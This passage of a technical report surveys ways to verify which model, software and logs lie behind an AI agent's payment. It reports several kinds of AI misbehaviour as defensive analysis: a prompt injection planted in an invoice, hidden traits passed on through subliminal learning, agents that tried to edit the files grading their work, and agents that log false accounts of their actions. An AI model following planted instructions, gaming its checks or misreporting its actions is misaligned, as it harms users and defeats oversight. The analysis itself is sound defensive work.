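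F has to be exact, but ordinary models aren't, because of the same rounding that interferes with replay. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The proof does its arithmetic modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion, so a total that reaches p wraps around to 0. A false calculation could pass if its totals wrapped around to the right values, so Solberg also proves that every quantity stays within limits that rule this out.

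Published proving times vary greatly, partly because they measure different things. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) also give figures, in addition to Solberg and Karvonen and colleagues.

| System and model | What the time covers | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general compiler, Llama 2 7B | one token | 2,646 s | Karvonen and colleagues |
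| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | one pass through the model | 803 s, plus 986 s for commitments | Karvonen and colleagues |
| zkLLM, Llama 2 7B | one complete inference | 388 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens of context, on a CPU | 104 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Sable, Qwen2.5 32B | 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | 92.5 s | Solberg |
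| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024-token windows in batches, on one GPU | about 111 tokens a second | Solberg |

Some estimates are much higher. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, one estimate is about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs, which is zkLLM's figures multiplied by 2,000. This is probably far too pessimistic, because one proof can cover thousands of tokens, as Sable's does, and a provider can reuse a commitment to the same weights.

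Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the overhead of FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, at 71 to 93 times the time a production server with eight GPUs takes to read the same text.

Ana could easily accept an extra few cents and two minutes for a 390-euro payment. The provider also has to serve the whole-number model from the start, which is a harder requirement. On a standard test text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 32B had the same top token as the ordinary model at only 86.3% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam, against 83.2% for the original. If the provider had served Ana the ordinary model, it couldn't reliably prove the answer afterwards with the whole-number version, because the two might have chosen different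 words.

Sable and FlashProve also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of the answer, the random choices and the point where the answer stops. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, so it suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights but doesn't check the random choices, and by default each proof checks only one token. A provider could also cut an answer short and still produce a valid proof of the shortened version.

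Song proposes leaving the provider's normal software alone and proving only random samples of the work. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k samples all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than one chance in 2⁴⁰ of getting a bad result accepted. But the tolerance is very wide. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Song accepts this because the usual ways to save money affect most of the computation. But an account number is only a few tokens, so the proof could still pass if someone changed the payee in Ana's payment request. The design is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and part of the zero-knowledge argument is unfinished.

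### Fingerprints from simple questions

An operator without the weights or the provider's help can still check which model is answering by sending it questions. Bruckner's method uses prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and different models favour different answers. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

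The verifier repeats ten such questions in four languages. It asks the same questions of a source it trusts, such as the developer's own service. For each question and language, this gives two sets of answer frequencies, P and Q. The distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Here KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log₂(P/M) over answers drawn from P. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sources have no answers in common. The verifier accepts the claimed name if the average distance is below a threshold.

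Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for $34.44. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that one threshold would wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept the same share of impostors. Using only eight combinations, or about 120 queries, raised the rate to 10.6%. The test was less accurate when the trusted source ran on a different provider's systems. It also excludes models that always reason before answering, which probably rules out some of the models people use for agents.

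It isn't clear how hard these fingerprints would be to imitate. Bruckner argues that an auditor can rephrase the questions endlessly, so a provider would have to match the real model's answers to any everyday question, which amounts to running that model. But Bruckner didn't test imitation, or whether the fingerprint survives rephrasing. The argument also seems too optimistic, because a provider that recognises the audit can simply send its questions to the real model. A small classifier could probably spot repeated requests for a random colour or city, in any wording. An auditor can make this harder by mixing the questions with ordinary requests.

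A provider could also use a substitute model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a test for this, which needs the claimed model's weights but no help from the provider. The test scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for the provider's likely temperature and counts the answers that still look unusual. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitute in one setting, where the previous release of the same Qwen model was served by its own developer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a way to estimate the share of requests that went to a substitute, provided the auditor already has that substitute's fingerprint.

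These tests assess an endpoint over many requests. If Ana's operator learns that a tenth of its requests went to a cheaper model, it still won't know whether the request involving her payment was among them.

| Check | What the verifier needs | What the provider has to do | What it shows about one past answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replay | weights, full input, seed | use an agreed seed | whether the named model would have chosen these tokens |
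| Activation fingerprints | weights, full input | record fingerprints | that someone ran the named model on this text |
| Committed features | public autoencoder and reference library | commit with each answer | that the revealed features look right |
| Full proof | commitment to the weights, the prompt and the answer | serve a provable version and make the proof | that this version produced the answer, as far as the proof covers it |
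| One-word questions | a trusted source of the same model | nothing | nothing |
| Surprise test | weights | nothing | very little |

For a closed model, replay is possible only for the developer or an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights.

### Signatures on a model's reasoning

Some providers already sign part of what their models return. Claude, for example, may write out its reasoning before it calls a tool. According to Anthropic's API documentation, the API returns this reasoning in separate blocks, each with a signature. When the agent's software sends back the tool's result, it must include the reasoning unchanged, and Anthropic's servers use the signature to confirm that Claude produced the reasoning. Google's Gemini API has a similar feature called thought signatures.

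This stops a customer from feeding the model forged reasoning, but it proves little to anyone else. Anthropic tells developers to treat the signature as an opaque value, and there is no published key that Ana or a court could use to check it. The signature also covers only the reasoning, not the payment request that follows. An operator could perhaps send a stored reasoning block back to the API to see whether Anthropic's servers accept it. Acceptance would suggest that Claude wrote the reasoning at some point, but not that the reasoning led to this payment.

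### Where the weights came from

Identifying a model doesn't show whether a developer trained it from scratch, adapted another company's model or tampered with a downloaded copy.

Signing the weights protects against tampering after release. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a tool that hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes, so anyone can check whether a downloaded copy has been changed. Such signatures don't cover the training data or the model's outputs, as Sharif (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*.

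Sharif's Internet-Draft, dated 31 March 2026 with an expiry date of 2 October, proposes a chain of signed statements that would cover both. Each one refers back to the one before it:

1. The training data statement contains a Merkle root of the hashes of every document.
2. The weights statement contains a hash of the weights.
3. The quantization statement, if the developer made a smaller version, records how much error this introduced in each layer.
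4. The deployment statement connects the weights to the key that a particular server uses for signing.
5. The output statement contains hashes of the request and the answer.

If Ana's bank received the last of these with a payment request, it could follow the chain back to the training data. But a signed statement can still be false. A developer could sign a hash of one dataset and train on another. A provider could run a cheap model and sign its answers with the key registered for an expensive one, unless protected hardware prevented this.

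Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that a model came from a declared training process. Liu cites a system that takes 16.8 seconds per training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that its largest model, with 13 billion parameters, takes 130.6 seconds to prove the operations it covers in a single 512-token challenge. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so proving a whole training run isn't practical yet.

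### Testing whether one model derives from another

Statistical tests can sometimes reveal a model's ancestry without the developer's help. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models. Rearranging the units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a model does, so there's no reason for similar units to be in the same positions in two separately trained models.

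The test first measures the similarity s₀ between the two sets of weights. It then shuffles the units of one model N times and measures the similarity after each shuffle, s₁ to s_N. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with sᵢ ≥ s₀) / (1 + N)

If the models are independent, the original order should look like any other shuffle, so a very small p is strong evidence of shared ancestry. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 210 pairs of open models and correctly identified every related pair. Somebody hiding a copied model could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the model's units, so Zhu and colleagues also developed one that first matches units by their activity, although it doesn't give an exact p-value.

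Outputs are less reliable evidence. Bruckner used one-word questions to assign models to families and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. In this test, one version of Cogito, which its developer had trained from a DeepSeek model, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But an NVIDIA model derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy further training, which can overwrite the original model's response patterns. Failing to find a resemblance is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

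### Traits that the training data don't reveal

A model can also inherit behaviour through distillation, in which a developer trains it on another model's outputs. If the new model started from its own random weights, comparing the two models' weights wouldn't reveal the connection. Experiments on subliminal learning show that even a careful inspection of the training data may miss what the data pass on.

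In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number in the right format and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%. They repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers after being trained on insecure code. Its student sometimes gave harmful answers too, even though they had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models asked to inspect the data couldn't reliably detect the hidden traits.

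The explanation seems to be that the teacher and student started from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, and let J describe how the outputs on some data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by about

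ε JᵀJΔ

where ε is the step size. The component of this change in the direction of Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. In the experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Later work suggests the effect is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced most of it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training largely removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts often did too. But finding them requires access to the teacher, or at least a good guess at which model it was, and someone investigating an unknown model's ancestry may have neither.

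A developer could avoid much of this problem by recording which model generated each part of the training data. Sharif's example of a training data statement has fields for licences and for a screening for statistical outliers, but none for the model that wrote the documents.

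## Attesting the machine and software that ran the agent

A signed statement that a server ran a particular model is only as reliable as whoever controls the signing key, which is often the operator. Remote attestation is meant to keep the key out of the operator's control. A processor records which software it loaded and signs the record with a key derived from a secret in the chip. Ana's bank could then identify the code that sent her payment request without relying on the operator's word.

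Operators usually combine attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer whose memory other software can't read or change, even software run by the operator or the cloud company. Recent server processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, using TDX on Intel chips and SEV-SNP on AMD chips.

### From a measurement to a decision

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the three main roles in attestation. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier assesses the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide what to do. In one example, a bank refuses to deal with a system unless it knows the system is in a good state.

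In Ana's case, the attester is the machine that runs her agent and the relying party is the bank. The check could go like this:

1. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel hashes the agent's software.
2. The bank sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
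3. The processor puts the hashes, its firmware version and the random number into a report and signs it.
4. The verifier checks the signature using the chip maker's certificates. It then compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.
5. The verifier sends its result to the bank, which decides whether to accept the payment.

Many machines combine the hashes from step 1 into one running value, called a measurement:

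new measurement = H(old measurement, H(next program))

Software can add to this value but can't reset it without restarting the machine. A malicious program therefore can't hide that it ran, because its hash was added before it started.

A match with the reference values shows only that the machine loaded the approved software. If the operator supplied those values, the bank learns only that the operator's machine runs the operator's program. For an independent check, someone would have to inspect the source code and confirm that building it gives the same hash.

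Who acts as verifier also matters. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, describes three arrangements. The bank could check the chip maker's certificates directly, or rely on a service run by either the cloud company or the hardware maker. If the cloud company also operates Ana's agent, its service can't provide an independent check.

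The report must also be tied to the payment request. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could get a good report from an approved machine and send the payment from a different one. To prevent this, software inside the TEE creates a key pair (sk, pk) and keeps the private key sk there. The processor includes a hash of the public key pk in its report:

report = Sign(chip key, measurement, random number, H(pk))
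request = Sign(sk, "pay 390 euros to this account")

The bank can use pk to check the request, then use the report to check that pk belongs to the approved software.

Spina and colleagues apply the same idea to the key for an encrypted web connection. But many services put a load balancer in front of their servers. It ends the customer's connection and opens a new one to the TEE, so the customer sees the load balancer's key instead of the TEE's. Spina and colleagues say this problem affects most real-world deployments. A secure connection also gives the bank no evidence to show a court later, so a signature on the request itself is more useful for tracing a payment.

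### What to measure in an agent

An agent's behaviour depends on much more than its main program. Spina and colleagues list checks for weights, standing instructions, safety filters and sources of documents. The table combines these with the tools and payment rules that Ana's agent would also need:

| Part of the agent | How the machine could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
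| Model weights | detect changes while decrypting them, and record a hash | whether they are the advertised model, unless its developer signed them |
| Standing instructions and filters | hash the files when they load | whether the instructions are sensible |
| Policy on payments | hash the rules | whether the rules match Ana's wishes |
| Code that runs the agent and calls its tools | hash the software package | code that the agent downloads or writes later |
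| Tools on other machines | ask those machines for their own reports | what the tools do, if their machines can't attest |
| Document sources | check a signed list of approved sources | whether the documents are honest |

Weights need different treatment because the files can exceed 100 GB and would take too long to hash at every start. Spina and colleagues instead suggest storing them with authenticated encryption, which reveals any change when the machine decrypts them. Successful decryption shows that someone with the right key encrypted these weights. An operator with that key could have encrypted a cheaper model, so the verifier also needs the developer's signature or a known hash.

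Agent software is often written in Python or another language that lets a program load new code while it runs. Spina and colleagues warn that hashing files at start-up may miss code loaded later. Ana's request also arrives after the machine has started, so the start-up measurement doesn't include it.

### Running a model on protected CPUs and GPUs

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting only the main processor (CPU) isn't enough. One available arrangement pairs a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX with an Nvidia GPU in its own confidential mode. Google Cloud documents how to create a confidential virtual machine with a GPU (cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026).

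A model could run on such a machine as follows:

1. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed report. Both reports depend on the same random number, so an attacker can't combine reports from different sessions.
2. A key server checks both reports, then releases the key for the encrypted weights.
3. The protected virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU. Data stay encrypted on the way between the two processors.
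4. The model answers prompts inside the protected CPU and GPU.

A server with eight GPUs needs eight GPU reports, and Spina and colleagues would reject the whole machine if one failed.

*EnclaveX* (2026) tested a similar design with Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H200. Its attestation software didn't slow the model down compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The protection itself has a cost, which varies greatly between tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured it on CPUs and on H100 GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used the newer B200:

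| Hardware | Model or software | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CPUs | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | under 10% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| H100 GPUs | language model inference | 4–8% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| One H100 with TDX | Mistral-7B | 17.7% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| One H100 with TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
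| B200 GPUs with TDX | tuned software | about 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 GPUs with TDX | standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to two things. Each operation that involves the CPU takes slightly longer, which matters less when the server handles many requests together. Encrypting traffic between GPUs also takes time, so models that run across several GPUs can slow down more. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of technology, so an independent test of their low figure would be useful.

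Even a 40% loss is small compared with the overhead of cryptographic proofs of inference, and attestation doesn't require the operator to serve a whole-number version of the model. It can also cover the agent's code. But attestation relies on trusting the chip maker and on nobody having extracted the chip's key, whereas a proof relies mainly on mathematics.

Many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers. A report from the agent's machine would then show which program sent the prompt, but not which model answered it. The model's servers would also need to attest to cover both.

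### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed format for putting this evidence into one signed record about an agent's run. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it was taking on the specification. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) has these main fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| subject | the name of the running process |
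| model | the provider, model name, version and a hash of the weights |
| runtime | the type of TEE and the measurement |
| policy | a hash of the rules, their version and whether the software enforces them |
| data_class | a label such as "confidential" |
| tool_transcript | the number of tool calls and a hash of their record |
| build_provenance | evidence of how someone built the software |
| appraisal | the verifier's result and the policy behind it |
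| transparency | a link to an entry in a public log |
| cnf | a public key associated with the record |

Most of these fields reuse existing standards. The outer format is the Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for signed claims about a device or program. The process name comes from SPIFFE and the build evidence from SLSA, while the verifier's result uses a draft format for attestation results. The tool record can cover calls made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, or A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

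If Ana's agent had produced such a record, an investigator could check which software the TEE had loaded and which payment rules applied. With a copy of the tool calls, they could also recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the copy. But they couldn't tell from the hash alone who received the money. If the operator hadn't kept the calls, the investigator would know that the agent made three tool calls but not what they were.

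*TRACE v0.1* seems to go too far in describing every field in its records as independently verifiable. The hardware can confirm that approved software wrote "confidential" in the data_class field, but not that the label was right. The sample record also names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights, but lists an AMD processor as the runtime. If Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, the agent's processor couldn't have measured those weights. Unless those servers supplied their own evidence, the hash would be an unverified value that the agent's software had copied into the record.

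Accounts differ on who wrote TRACE. The Linux Foundation credits AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes OPAQUE as the developer and the other four as supporters. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

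The TRACE specification, a software library and a reference implementation are available. The June version supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100, but may have breaking changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the library in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations use it. The announcement quotes several supporters but names no organisation that relies on TRACE in production.

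Infosecurity Magazine reports that Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, claims wide use of TRACE would make it possible to limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". For Ana's payment, the record could at best show which software ran and which rules it applied. If those rules allowed payments of up to 400 euros to anyone, TRACE would correctly record that the agent followed them when it paid the thief.

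### What happens after the machine starts

Attestation usually checks the software when it starts, but an attacker could change it later. Spina and colleagues propose repeating the checks throughout a run, by default every 60 seconds. Software inside the TEE would compare important parts of the kernel with approved values and look for unexpected programs or network connections. A brief change between two checks could still go unnoticed, and an agent can make a payment in much less than 60 seconds. Some attacks also change only data and no code, such as setting a value that marks an ordinary user as an administrator.

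Prompt injection also works without changing the code. Ana's agent can have the approved weights, instructions and tools and still follow the planted line in the invoice. Spina and colleagues place this attack outside the scope of attestation.

Memory makes it harder even to decide what the measurement should cover. If an agent saves notes after each task, including them in its identity would mean approving a new agent almost every day. Leaving them out would mean that a malicious note could change the agent's behaviour without changing its identity. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, leave memory out on purpose, along with weights, skills and tool versions. They fix only the agent's mandate, its forbidden actions and a ceiling on its authority. Together these form a "seed" S, whose hash is the agent's identity:

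H = h(S)

The agent can learn as much as it likes while H stays the same. Each action π has to pass through a gate that estimates its effects A(π), such as reading a secret or changing a policy. The gate allows the action only if

A(π) ⊑ ℓ

where ℓ is the ceiling and ⊑ means "uses no more authority than". Because the gate judges effects, renaming an action doesn't help. It can also refuse a combination of permitted actions, such as reading a secret and then sending it over the network. The agent may tighten its own limits, but loosening them requires the operator's signature and produces a new H.

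Qin and colleagues prove that over n checks the chance of any action exceeding the ceiling is at most

δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

These terms are the chances that the gate misjudges an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone substitutes a different seed with the same hash. None of them depends on what the agent has learned, as long as the agent can't write to the seed or the gate. Keeping δ_A small is the difficult part. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no checker can be reliable for every possible action, because the general problem is undecidable.

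Qin and colleagues tested the gate on software tasks with two small models. Without it, in 27% of Mistral's runs and 31% of Qwen's, the agent tried to edit the files that graded its work. The gate blocked all of these attempts. They also tried 32 ways to bypass it. A simple list of forbidden names let 75% of them through, while a gate that traced which file the program opened let none through. These results are encouraging for file edits, where the effects are easy to define, but it is less clear how well the method would work for an agent that browses websites or negotiates with suppliers.

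An investigator also can't learn much from an unchanged H about why the agent chose a particular account. If the agent had saved a false note weeks ago that supplier S had changed banks, the note wouldn't alter H. To explain a payment based on that note, the investigator would need a copy of the agent's memory from the time of the payment, or at least a hash of it to check a later copy against.

H also doesn't prove that the operator used the gate. A dishonest operator could publish the correct seed but run an agent that ignores it. Someone who doesn't trust the operator would therefore want the TEE to measure the gate's code and the seed as well.

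### When the chip's key gets out

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on TEEs that require physical access to the machine. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and in October TEE.fail extended such attacks to the newer DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail extracted keys from machines protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, sometimes including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

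These attacks undermined the central guarantee of attestation, that a valid report comes from genuine hardware running the listed software inside a TEE. Someone with an attestation key can sign a report for software that never ran there. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged TDX report that contained meaningless measurements but still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Nvidia's system was vulnerable too, because it relies on the protected virtual machine. The researchers showed that an attacker could use stolen keys to make AI workloads appear protected by a TEE when they were running without one.

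Intel (2025) replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same view, and according to the forum post, AMD planned no firmware updates. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix would require changes to the processor's memory encryption hardware, and that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack this way.

This is reasonable protection if Ana's operator rents its machines from a cloud company and can't enter the building. It doesn't help if the operator owns the server, because the party Ana distrusts then has physical access to it. The bank therefore needs to know where the machine is and who can reach it, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't show.

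Physical security may not be enough to protect attestation keys on some older processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the root secret behind their attestation keys. A verifier could reject reports from Milan processors, but this would also exclude honest operators who still use them.

A stolen key also casts doubt on old records. The bank's random number shows that a report is fresh only if the bank is waiting for the answer. Someone who gets the chip's key months later, and has a copy of that number, could backdate a new report to the day of Ana's payment. An investigator couldn't tell it from a genuine one by its signature, so they would need evidence that the original report existed at the time, such as an entry in a log that the attacker couldn't change.

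## Logs that reveal tampering

Someone who steals a chip's attestation key can sign a backdated report, but can't retroactively add it to a log that outsiders were already watching. A log is tamper-evident if its readers can detect later changes. The operator can still alter an old entry, but anyone who kept a small piece of evidence from before the change can show that the log was altered.

Kamimura (2026) points out in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* that an operator can edit, reorder or delete entries in an ordinary log unnoticed, so an auditor can't tell an hour with no events from an hour whose events were deleted.

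### Linking each entry to the one before

Suppose the software around Ana's agent writes four entries:

1. Ana's request arrives.
2. The sub-agent reads invoice 17.
3. The sub-agent reports an account number.
4. The bank tool asks the bank to send 390 euros to that account.

A hash chain gives each entry e a value that also depends on the value before it:

c₁ = H(e₁)
c₂ = H(c₁, e₂)
c₃ = H(c₂, e₃)
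c₄ = H(c₃, e₄)

If somebody changes the account number in entry 3, c₃ changes, and so does c₄. The last value, called the head, therefore depends on every entry and on their order.

The chain alone doesn't constrain the operator, who can change entry 3 and recompute c₃ and c₄. The new chain will be just as consistent as the old one. Ana can detect the change only if she, or someone she trusts, already has the original c₄. A careful design therefore has the operator sign each new head and send it out:

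signed head = Sign(operator's key, number of entries, c₄, time)

If the operator later signs a different log of four entries, Ana will have two signed heads that contradict each other. She can show both to a court, which won't need to trust her, because only someone with the operator's key could have signed them. But she needs a recent head. If she has only c₃, the operator can drop entry 4 and present the first three entries as the whole log, because a shortened chain is still valid.

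### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

Checking one entry in a long chain takes a lot of data. To confirm that an early payment leads to the signed head, the bank has to recompute every later link. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, the bank could need about 34 MB of data, even if the operator sent only a 32-byte hash of each entry.

A Merkle tree, the structure that the intent chain also uses, makes the proof much shorter. Let h₁ to h₄ be the hashes of Ana's four entries. The operator combines them in pairs:

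h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)
h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
R₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The operator then signs the root, R₄, as the head of the log. To prove that the payment is in the log, it sends entry 4, h₃ and h₁₂ to the bank. The bank hashes the entry to get h₄, hashes h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄, hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root, and compares the result with the signed R₄.

This is called an inclusion proof. It needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The bank also doesn't have to see anyone else's entries.

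A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log since an earlier version. Suppose Ana saved the root when the log had three entries, R₃ = H(h₁₂, h₃). The operator sends her h₁₂, h₃ and h₄. She recomputes R₃ from h₁₂ and h₃, and R₄ from all three hashes. If both results match the signed roots, nobody has changed the first three entries. In a log of about a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

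Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, relies on both kinds of proof. Kamimura takes it as a model for AI records.

### Showing every reader the same log

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing Ana one in which the payee in entry 4 is supplier S and showing an auditor another in which the payee is the thief. Each log would have its own valid root and proofs, so neither Ana nor the auditor would notice anything wrong unless they compared roots.

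Outside witnesses can do this comparison for them. A witness remembers the last root it saw, and the process works like this:

1. The operator sends the witness a new root, with a consistency proof from the previous one.
2. The witness checks the proof. If it is valid, the witness signs the new root.
3. Readers reject any root that doesn't have enough witness signatures.

The witness never needs to read the entries, so it doesn't learn about Ana's payments.

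Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures on each root. Two contradictory roots would need 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses would have to sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses. With a threshold of two it wouldn't need any, because it could show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to another two.

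Kamimura also recommends external anchoring, which means regularly publishing the root where the operator can't change it, such as on a public blockchain or through a timestamping service. Anchoring also dates the entries. If a root was public on the day after Ana's payment, every entry under it existed by then.

Companies are starting to sell logs of this kind. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a product that Traefik Labs planned to release at the end of September. Its gateway checks agents' requests and records whether it allows or refuses each one. Hashes of those records go into a transparency log with separately administered witnesses, while the records stay with the customer. The article is a product announcement and contains no test results.

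It would matter to Ana that the announcement describes the witnesses as outside the team that runs the platform, because that might still mean another department of the same company. The witnesses also protect only the history they have already signed, so the operator could still change entries it made since the last signature.

An IETF working group is standardising many of these pieces under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Under SCITT, Ana's operator would sign a statement about the payment and send it to a transparency service. The service would check that the statement met its registration policy, add it to the log and return a receipt proving that the statement is in the log. The bank could then check the statement and receipt together. The group designed SCITT mainly for software, but Kamimura argues that the group's charter is broad enough to cover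 records of what AI systems do. A registration policy might require a known signer, but the service couldn't verify that the money went where the signer claimed.

### False entries and missing ones

If the agent's software writes "paid 390 euros to S" when the money went to the thief, every proof about that entry will still succeed. Stone (2026) acknowledges in *AIVS* that an agent that controls its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start. Early logging still helps a little, because the operator has to commit to its account before it knows what evidence other people have.

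An event that nobody logged leaves no hash, so no proof can reveal that it is missing. Kamimura aims for "provably complete" records, but inclusion and consistency proofs can establish completeness only for events that have entered the log. Kamimura also suggests numbering the records, so that a jump from 103 to 105 reveals a gap. This works if a program assigned number 104 before anyone tried to hide the event. But a program can skip the logging step entirely without using a number, and then there is no gap to find.

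How likely these failures are depends partly on who writes the record:

| Who writes it | What the writer can record | What the record may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | its steps and its stated reasons | anything the model leaves out or describes wrongly |
| The software that runs the agent | prompts, model outputs and tool calls | actions that bypass this software, and anything the operator removes |
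| The tool or gateway | each request that passes through it, and the reply | the agent's reason for the request, and requests by another route |
| The receiving service | the request that arrived and what the service did | everything that happened earlier |

The bank's record is probably Ana's best evidence of where the money went, because the operator doesn't control it. But the bank never saw the invoice, so its record can't help her find the planted line.

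*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each party record its own part in an interaction. The user's software would record requests and approvals, the agent would record actions and delegations, and outside services would record results. An identifier would travel with the request so that an auditor could connect the records later. The architecture also keeps the store of records separate from the agent, because an agent's records about itself can't, on their own, stop it from later denying its actions to a third party.

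Comparing two parties' records can reveal an omission. Suppose the operator's log contains payments 101, 102 and 104, while the bank's contains 101, 102, 103 and 104. Either the operator left out payment 103, or somebody used the agent's credentials without going through its software. If a payment appears only in the operator's log, the request may have failed, or one of the logs may be wrong. If both logs contain payment 103 but give different account numbers, the bank can settle the matter by producing the request signed by the bank tool.

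Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar use. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If each agent recorded the request it received and the one it sent, an auditor can find where "cheap" disappeared from the request.

This only works for events that at least two parties saw. Nobody outside the operator's systems saw the sub-agent read the invoice, so the operator could leave out that step without creating a mismatch. Two parties could also agree on a false story. A payment that bypassed the agent's software might not carry the shared identifier, so the auditor would have to match it by account, amount and time.

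### What three proposals protect

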